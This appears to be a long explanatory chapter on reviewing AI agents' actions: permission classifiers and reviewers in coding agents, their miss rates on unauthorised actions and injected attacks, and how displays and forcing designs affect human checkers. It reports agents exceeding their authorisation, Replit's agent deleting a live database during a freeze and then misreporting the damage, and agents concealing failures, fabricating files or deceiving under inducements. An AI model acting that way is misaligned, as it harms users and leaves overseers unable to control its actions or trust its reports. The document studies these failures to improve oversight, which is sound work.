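*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced 128 requests for routine computer maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files, written to be ambiguous to varying degrees. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on these requests. When a request named its exact target, the agents almost never tried to change anything off limits. When a request gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", Codex tried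 to change something off limits 75% of the time, and the other two agents 31% of the time each. An agent that recognised the ambiguity could have asked whose files to delete, but the experiment didn't count questions, so these percentages don't show how often the agents failed to ask.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the request's limits, for example that the agent could delete only Alex's files, in one part of the development system. In 384 reruns, no agent proposed an action outside those limits. The researchers took the sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a hurried user's answer might not be. Still, a question at the start that got the same information from the user could have prevented nearly all of these errors.

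### How Claude Code's auto mode works

A second model, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can question an action that the agent itself doesn't doubt. The December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode for new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Each action goes through up to four steps:

1. The software applies the user's own rules. If a rule requires a question, the user still gets a permission prompt.
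2. Actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can usually undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of files.
3. The remaining actions, including most shell commands and anything sent over the network, go to the classifier. This is a separate language model, by default Claude Sonnet 5.
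4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except for simple look-ups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for withholding them: the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and hostile text in a file or web page can't reach it directly. The drawback is that if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

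A quick first stage answers yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, which reasons before it decides. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second stage could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

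In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that people who review every action carefully may lose some protection by switching to auto mode.

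The default block list covers permanently deleting files that existed before the session, changing live systems, moving sensitive data out of the project and changing who has access. It also covers code changes that no person has approved and attempts by the agent to alter its own permissions.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code shows permission prompts again, and auto mode resumes once the user approves one. The user can also open a list of recent blocks and approve an action there. In unattended sessions, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. None of this helps when the classifier wrongly allows an action, because the user gets no prompt for it.

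Auto mode is for programming, but a similar classifier for payments would probably have let the sawmill's payment through. It would have received the clerk's instruction to pay everything due by Friday and then a payment to a known supplier. It would not have received the fraudster's email or the supplier file, because both were tool results, which the classifier isn't given. The one-line rule about changed account numbers would have caught the payment.

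### Evidence from use and from outside testers

In the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode than under manual approval (2.4% against 6.3%), and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity. The sessions are from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default.

Users chose their own mode, so auto mode may look safer than it is if they kept riskier projects under manual approval. It could also look worse than it is if they chose it for long sessions, which have more chances to go wrong. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in one mode, that mode's rate of serious harm will look lower. Anthropic could learn much more by assigning modes at random, or by comparing the same users before and after the default changed in August.

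Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never been able to access. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

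Across both sets of attacks, including the one Anthropic had studied, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If it had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks at first, the other two figures imply that it still missed nearly 8% of them after the changes. Neither number is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

Auto mode did much worse on the 128 ambiguous requests. In their original test, published in April, Ji and colleagues recorded 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. This was partly because a fixed rule exempts file edits from the classifier's checks. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited the underlying records directly, so 51 unauthorised changes were never checked.

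The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did review (70.3%). It blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions on these requests did not distinguish between the two. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing the 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Their four kinds of task were also artificial, and they tested only one model as the agent.

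### What the checker was never told

The rerun by Yang and colleagues in November better explains the misses. The three products' checkers let through between 54% and 93% of unauthorised actions, but 132 of the 143 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, the answer key allowed the agent to delete only Alex's files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about this limit.

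The researchers then showed the checkers the same actions again, with and without the sentence stating the limits:

| Checker | Missed without the limits | Missed with the limits | False alarms without the limits | False alarms with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| **Codex** | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| **Qwen Code** | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell here, although catching more bad actions usually means stopping more good ones. Each product's checker judged the actions of that product's own agent, so the rows can't be used to rank the products. The checkers were also inconsistent. In three rounds without the limits, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, whereas a fixed rule would have given the same answers each time.

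Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex missed 82 of 84 unauthorised actions, compared with 77 before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

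Seeing the results of the agent's tools helped checkers only when the limits were also stated. In a shared test with several models as checkers, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results cut them to 2%. Tool results helped most when an agent cancelled a job by its number, because a checker can't tell from the number alone whose job it is. With the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Claude Code withholds tool results from its classifier to protect it from hostile text, but this risks missing more unauthorised actions.

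Before paying for a better checker, the furniture maker should therefore write down whom the agent may pay, from which account and up to what amount. These written limits help both the agent and the second model, and some can become fixed rules.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a fixed boundary. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run commands, but normally can't use the network. It needs permission only for actions that cross the boundary. With Auto-review on, a second agent, instead of the user, decides most of these requests.

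Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

Auto-review's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, lists the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results among the reviewer's inputs. The reviewer can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. It can therefore find out whose job an agent wants to cancel, but it is also more exposed to misleading text. OpenAI's testers found cases where someone could mislead it into approving commands.

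The reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. But in Yang and colleagues' second run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. Its explanations for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. Those would be sensible criteria for deciding which actions a person needs to check, but they are poor grounds for letting an agent do something like delete a colleague's files.

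After three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but Auto-review checks the retry too. Actions inside the sandbox get no review, so an agent could still ruin the files it has permission to edit.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison of how well the two products resist hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. With the checks off, the success rates were 0.09% for Claude Code and 19.03% for Codex. Auto-review seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Willison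 has asked for more independent confirmation of the results.

### Models that trust a tool, and teams that check less

A model can accept a false assurance much as people do, even though repeated prompts don't bore it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis program as evidence. The researchers falsified some notes to list a missing safeguard as present, and others to list an existing safeguard as missing. The study used 916 pairs of flawed and repaired code and eleven model configurations.

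False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing safeguard and find it. The mammogram readers made a similar mistake when they looked less closely at images that an AI system had called clear. An agent's report that it paid fourteen invoices "with no exceptions" is also an assurance, so a second model that reads the report may be less critical in the cases where the manager most needs its help.

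Telling models to be more sceptical didn't reliably help, and the instruction that worked best at first failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were false worked better. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

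Adding more agents can make checking worse. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs under $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

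With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. A lower score isn't clearly an error when the goals conflict, but dividing up the work clearly changed the choice the same model made.

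Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffused responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for safety failures, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program.

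These agents were building software together, not approving one another's actions, so the figures don't measure how well a second model works as a checker. They are still a reason to be wary of adding a third and fourth reviewer in the hope that one of them will catch the problem. If the furniture maker uses one agent to read invoices, another to match them and a third to pay, it should make one of them responsible for comparing the final payment with the supplier file.

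### Using a risk score to assign human readers

A second model can also determine how much human attention a case gets, without approving anything itself. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with almost 106,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

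*Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Radiologists still found more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, and the false alarm rates were nearly equal, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the standard group.

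The trial also followed the women to count cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the radiologists had presumably missed. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 of these cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new method was no worse.

The argument for applying this to agents is that reviewers have little time and most of their cases are harmless. A company could give every payment a short human check and have a second person compare the riskiest tenth with the original records. This would be more cautious than auto mode or Auto-review because a person would check every payment, just as a person in MASAI read every mammogram, however low its score.

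The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from assigning readers by risk, because the marks on the images may have helped the radiologists find more cancers. The software scored the same images that the radiologists read, but a score based only on an agent's payment request would leave out the warehouse record and the supplier file, and could make the sawmill's payment look safe. Unlike in cancer screening, a fraudster who learns how the scoring works can split a large payment into small ones to get a low score.

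A company would also struggle to tell whether its score works. The comparison of cancers diagnosed between screenings was based on 175 cases among nearly 106,000 women. The furniture maker, with fourteen invoices a week and one error in five hundred, would see one or two wrong payments a year, which is too few to test a score. It would need a score already tested on the payments of many other companies.

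## What the reviewer is shown

When the finance manager approved the sawmill's payment, everything in the prompt came from the agent, which had taken the account number from the fraudster's email. Comparing the prompt with the agent's summary or stated reasons would have tested only whether the agent's statements were consistent, not whether they were true.

A reviewer can assess anything on the screen by asking whether it would look different if the claim were false. The agent had no reason to doubt the email, so it would have reported the bank details as up to date whether they were genuine or not. If one changed account in a hundred is fraudulent, the manager should still put the chance of fraud at one in a hundred after reading that line. But if phone calls to suppliers expose nine frauds in ten, a confirmation by phone from the sawmill lowers the chance to about one in a thousand.

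The display also affects how much effort a check takes. If the prompt had shown the old account number beside the new one, the manager could have compared them without opening the supplier file.

### Three studies of one agent's displays

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested several displays for Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft, in three studies with 12 participants each. The first study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists every step with explanations, screenshots and periodic summaries. In this study, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. On the aquarium task, the agent often couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and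 decided to trust it anyway.

Participants found the ordinary display long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers made shorter summaries of finished tasks by hand, in three designs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged whether each answer was correct.

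| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| **Citation** | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| **Specification** | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart showed participants little except the agent's steps, which can seem reasonable even when the answer is wrong. The specification directed their attention to the result. But participants used each design on different tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. They also spent about two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the agent's full record more often, so the extra reading could explain why they caught some of the errors.

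For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking on one took the reader to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

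The study reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. For example, participants who found an error took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 seconds with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by the spread of about 62 seconds gives a *g* of −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that participants were faster with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

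| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | *g* | 95% interval for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdicts** | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| **Time taken, when participants found an error** | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| **Confidence from 1 to 7, when they missed one** | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For correct verdicts, it runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't show whether the new interface made people more accurate. If the true effect were 0.18, researchers would need roughly 500 people in each of two separate groups to detect it reliably, or fewer if everyone tried both displays. The interval for speed also includes zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several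 verdicts from one person as if they came from different people. A study of 12 people is useful for finding out how a display misleads people, but it is too small to establish how often that happens.

The study's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants wrongly rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the ordinary display. Those who missed errors with the new display felt surer of themselves.

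This is less surprising given that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own record. If the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the reader saw a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant reported being able to check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. However, the comparison may understate the value of a good display, because participants could use the web freely and many redid the task.

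### When explanations help

Explanations of an AI system's advice often make people more willing to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compiles 29 comparisons from earlier research. In eight of them, people given an AI's answers and explanations did better than either the person or the AI alone. In three of those eight, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did too. In all of the other five, the explanation let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, so other researchers might have found a less clean split.

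Most of the unsuccessful explanations described how the AI reached its answer, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Even a fully accurate explanation of this kind can leave the reader unable to tell whether the answer is right.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves, and accept the answer if neither seems worthwhile. The paper tests this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

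The highlighted path made people accept fewer wrong exits on the largest mazes, but made no clear difference on small and medium-sized ones. Tracing a line is much quicker than solving a large maze, but it saves little time on a small one. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") didn't help even on large mazes, because following it was hard work. When the path changed colour after passing through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

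This fits the earlier rule for when a check is worth making. A good display reduces the effort of checking or makes a check more likely to reveal the error. A merely persuasive explanation does neither. It makes the reviewer think an error is less likely when the real chance hasn't changed, so she checks less often and the work is no better.

Mistakes were easier for reviewers to catch in the mazes than in most office work, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. In the sawmill case, the agent's steps contain nothing as obvious as a path through a wall. The reviewer can see the mistake only when the old account number appears next to the new one, so the display has to get the old number from a source other than the agent's report.

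### Citations, confidence, assumptions and changes

A citation passes this test if the reader can see the relevant passage and has good reason to trust its source. Fok and Weld name factual questions answered from trusted sources as a rare case where a quoted passage is enough to verify an answer. But a citation shows only that the source contains the claim. The agent could have accurately cited the fraudster's email for the account number, but this would have helped the manager only if the agent had also labeled the source as an unconfirmed email. A citation also helps only readers who open it, and some participants in the Magentic-UI studies didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim. One participant pointed out that citations lead readers to the same sources the agent used, when other sources might disagree.

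A statement of confidence gives the reviewer nothing to check. It can help her decide where to look if the agent is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. In three of Fok and Weld's comparisons, people who saw an AI's answer with its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. But if an agent correctly gives each of 1,000 payments a 99% chance of being right, about ten are wrong and the figure doesn't show which. The agent would also probably have been confident about account 4471. A green tick has the same weakness and doesn't include a number. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study complained that the ticks made the system seem 100% confident.

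Lists of assumptions work better, because a reviewer can often check an assumption from what she already knows. The agent in the aquarium task assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, and residency affects the ticket price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed this assumption in the ordinary display, though a family reading "assumes you live outside Washington" could correct it at once. A similar list would have shown the cooperative's board what its analysts meant by productivity. But an agent can list only the assumptions it has identified, and some participants reasonably worried that a very short list meant something was missing.

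The last option is to show changes side by side, as programmers do with a "diff", which displays the old and new versions of a file and marks every difference. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent present all its changes this way after finishing a whole unit of work, though they haven't tested the idea. A diff works well for the sawmill's account number because the reviewer can see the change at a glance and the old value comes from the company's file. Software should produce the comparison directly from the records, because an agent's description of its changes might leave some out. A diff is much less useful for catching omissions. The 20 rejected panels wouldn't appear in it, because the agent never changed the delivery record. A diff of 2,000 lines would also be about as tiring to read as a full trace.

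### An agent that was wrong about its own damage

All these displays become unreliable if they depend on an agent that misreports its own work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that the rollback function, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work.

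The function did work. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes posts in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He also accused it of covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, and of lying about a test. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the application was only a demonstration but contained real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

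Nobody can tell from the message whether the agent invented its claim about the rollback or lacked the information. The agent later said that it had "panicked", but that explanation came from the same unreliable source. Lemkin could have checked the rollback claim without knowing why the agent made it. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function, apparently from Replit's own documentation, which includes "any database changes". Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement from the agent.

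People usually worry that an agent will report success when it has failed. Here the agent also exaggerated the damage, which can do harm too. Someone who believes the data is gone may spend weeks rebuilding it, or overwrite the copy that could have restored it.

### Agents that hide failure

Experiments show that agents often conceal ordinary failures without being asked to. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested agents running on 11 models with 200 tasks that they couldn't properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. They counted a failure as concealed when the final report would make the user think the task had succeeded. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive, but some logs are hard to explain as honest mistakes, because they show the agent finding no value and then giving the user a specific one.

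Agents that couldn't open the file they needed gave an answer without mentioning the problem 62.5% of the time, averaged over the models. In another test, the file was unreadable but a similar one was in the same folder, and agents used the substitute without saying so in 54% of cases. When the user wanted a document that didn't exist online, agents fabricated a file and presented it as the download in 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it left any hint that the file was artificial.

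They tried several remedies on three of the models. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems promptly reduced concealment from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the demand for a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, also helped, with one model's rate falling from 87.5% to 52.5%.

The result about formats complicates the advice to use standard forms when one agent hands work to another. If a form requires a hospital's current capacity and the agent can't find the figure, it may invent one. The form should therefore accept "not found", and the software should send those cases to a person.

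The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except that one added an inducement to deceive, such as a reward, a threat of replacement, a conflicting demand or a weak check. In tasks where agents used tools and reported what they found, the models deceived the user in 2% to 24% of cases without an inducement and 27% to 81% with one. The lower figures may reflect better models, but the tasks also differ from those of Guo and colleagues, so we can't measure the improvement by comparing the two studies.

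With an inducement, the average deception rate was 37% in coding, 51% in tool use and 87% in long tasks during which the facts changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because tests can expose a false claim. This is plausible, but two of the Claude models deceived more often in coding than in tool use. The coding tasks also counted attempts to cheat the tests, which differ somewhat from false reports.

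Xu and colleagues designed the inducements to provoke deception, so the higher rates are not estimates of how often agents deceive in ordinary work. But the inducements are fairly ordinary. In one example of a weak check, the system confirmed only that all the attachments were present and otherwise relied on the agent's word, and many approval screens probably do little more.

### What an agent should report

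Guo and colleagues ask what an agent must tell users to keep them adequately informed about a task, and note that researchers have hardly studied this. The evidence on displays and concealed failure suggests that a report should cover at least the following:

- What the agent checked, and against which record. "Invoice verified" is impossible to test, but a reviewer can look up "quantity matches line 3 of the purchase order".
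- What it assumed, including any figure it estimated and any source it substituted for the one requested.
- What it couldn't find or didn't open. This should be separate from evidence that contradicts the result, since the remedy for missing information is to look for it.
- What nobody can undo after the next step, and how long any chance of reversal lasts.

As much of this information as possible should come from sources other than the agent. Software can compare the log of files the agent opened with the company's list of records required for every payment. For the sawmill's invoice, this check would have shown the manager that the agent never opened the delivery record, even though the agent didn't treat the omission as important. Information about what can be undone should come from the bank or the software provider, because an agent can be wrong about it, as Replit's was.

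Mitchell and colleagues also propose comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions to find discrepancies. A second model could do this on every task, though Liu and Gao's results suggest that it should check each claim separately instead of judging the report as a whole. Neither measure would catch a false statement that the agent copied correctly from a source, such as the fraudster's email.

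### The sawmill's payment request, written badly and well

A bad request for the sawmill's payment might read:

> The oak panels invoice is verified and matched. The supplier's bank details are up to date. Pay €18,400 to the account ending 4471?

The manager can't test any of this from the screen, and it would read the same if the account were genuine. "Verified" and "matched" also hide the missing delivery check. A better request would be:

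> **Pay €18,400 to the sawmill? This bank account is new.**
>
> - Account for this payment: ends 4471
> - Account in the supplier file: ends 2093
> - Source of the new number: an email received on Tuesday, which nobody has confirmed
> - Checked: price and quantity against the purchase order
> - Not opened: the warehouse's delivery record
> - Assumed: all 400 panels arrived and were accepted
> - If this is wrong: the bank may not be able to recover the money
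>
> To confirm the account, call the sawmill on the number in the supplier file, not one from the email.

Software can fill in both account numbers and the line about the unopened record, so these don't depend on the agent's honesty. The manager can see that the accounts differ without opening anything. If she checks the assumption about the panels, she will also find the 20 rejected panels.

Nobody has tested this wording, and the reviewer could still click "approve" without calling. Some designs go further and have the reviewer make her own judgement before seeing the agent's proposal. The longer request would also lose much of its effect if she saw it for all fourteen payments. The agent compared every invoice only with its order, so the warning about the delivery record would appear each time, and she would probably skip it by the last few. The company would do better to have software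 compare every invoice with its delivery record before any request reaches her, and keep the longer request for the one payment with a new bank account.

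## Getting the reviewer to judge independently

Even with the better payment request, the manager can still click "approve" without phoning the sawmill. Some designs make this harder by making her think before she can accept anything, for instance by having her give her own answer before she sees the agent's. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative diagnosis before going on. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that the most feasible way to reduce automation bias is to get people to engage with advice and verify it, since explanations alone often aren't enough.

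### Slower access to the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, and its suggestions were wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer alone first and then decide whether to change their answer. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

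| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picked the right ingredient, all questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Participants who answered alone first started out just like the people with no AI, so about half of them presumably chose the right ingredient at first. Many must then have switched to the AI's wrong one.

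Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants also became less willing to accept good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with the forcing designs.

That trade is worth making only when errors are common or expensive. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, and forcing changes the manager's decisions by the same amounts, so she catches 19 more of every hundred wrong payments and stops five more of every hundred sound ones. Even ignoring the cost of her time, forcing would be worthwhile only if a missed error cost about 130 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop costs a €5 phone call, that threshold is about €650. The sawmill's €18,400 far exceeds it, but the €60 sandpaper invoice doesn't reach it.

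Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people resisted wrong suggestions best when using the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people in the upper half on this measure, and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, where the gain was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard. But the two halves gained almost equally (21 and 17 points) on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, which weakens the evidence for their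 conclusion.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The results may differ because a person can see the rice on a plate but can't tell from a picture whether a patient will become violent, although one null result isn't enough to confirm this.

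Of the three designs, the wait probably suits agents least, because someone who has left an agent running will spend the 30 seconds in another window. A button that reveals the agent's verdict makes more sense, if the screen already shows the invoice and the company's records so the reviewer can judge the invoice before pressing it. Holding back part of the answer is less promising. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial AI solutions than when they saw no explanation, but complete solutions reduced that reliance even more.

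### Radiologists who answered first

Experts might be more likely than online workers to keep a correct first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's findings together with each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's findings and could then revise them.

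When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who saw its answer immediately agreed with it in 71% of their diagnoses, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. Some of the extra agreement was misplaced. On findings where experts rarely disagree, which makes the answer key most reliable, the radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately were more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The study included so few radiologists that differences this small could easily be due to chance.

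Unlike the people judging meals, the eight radiologists who answered first almost never changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about one for every twenty disagreements with the AI. They would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer, since it was right 94% of the time and they were right 90%.

Answering first didn't take longer. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, perhaps because those who had already answered paid little attention to the advice. They called it useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the other group. The order also made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's marks on findings that needed immediate care (67% and 65% in the two groups). Radiologists may examine these findings closely whatever the AI suggests.

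A reviewer's independent answer is useful only if she has, or can get, information the agent lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the success came from people answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. People's advantage in knowledge shrinks as models learn more. The finance manager's advantage will last longer, because it comes from being able to make phone calls and check the warehouse.

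### Looking up the sawmill's details first

For the sawmill's invoice, the company could have the manager judge first by hiding the agent's proposed payment until she has filled in two boxes. One asks for the last four digits of the sawmill's account number in the supplier file, and the other for the number of panels the warehouse accepted. She opens the file and enters 2093, then checks with the warehouse and enters 380. The software then shows her that the agent proposes to pay €18,400 to an account ending in 4471, although 380 panels at €46 each come to €17,480.

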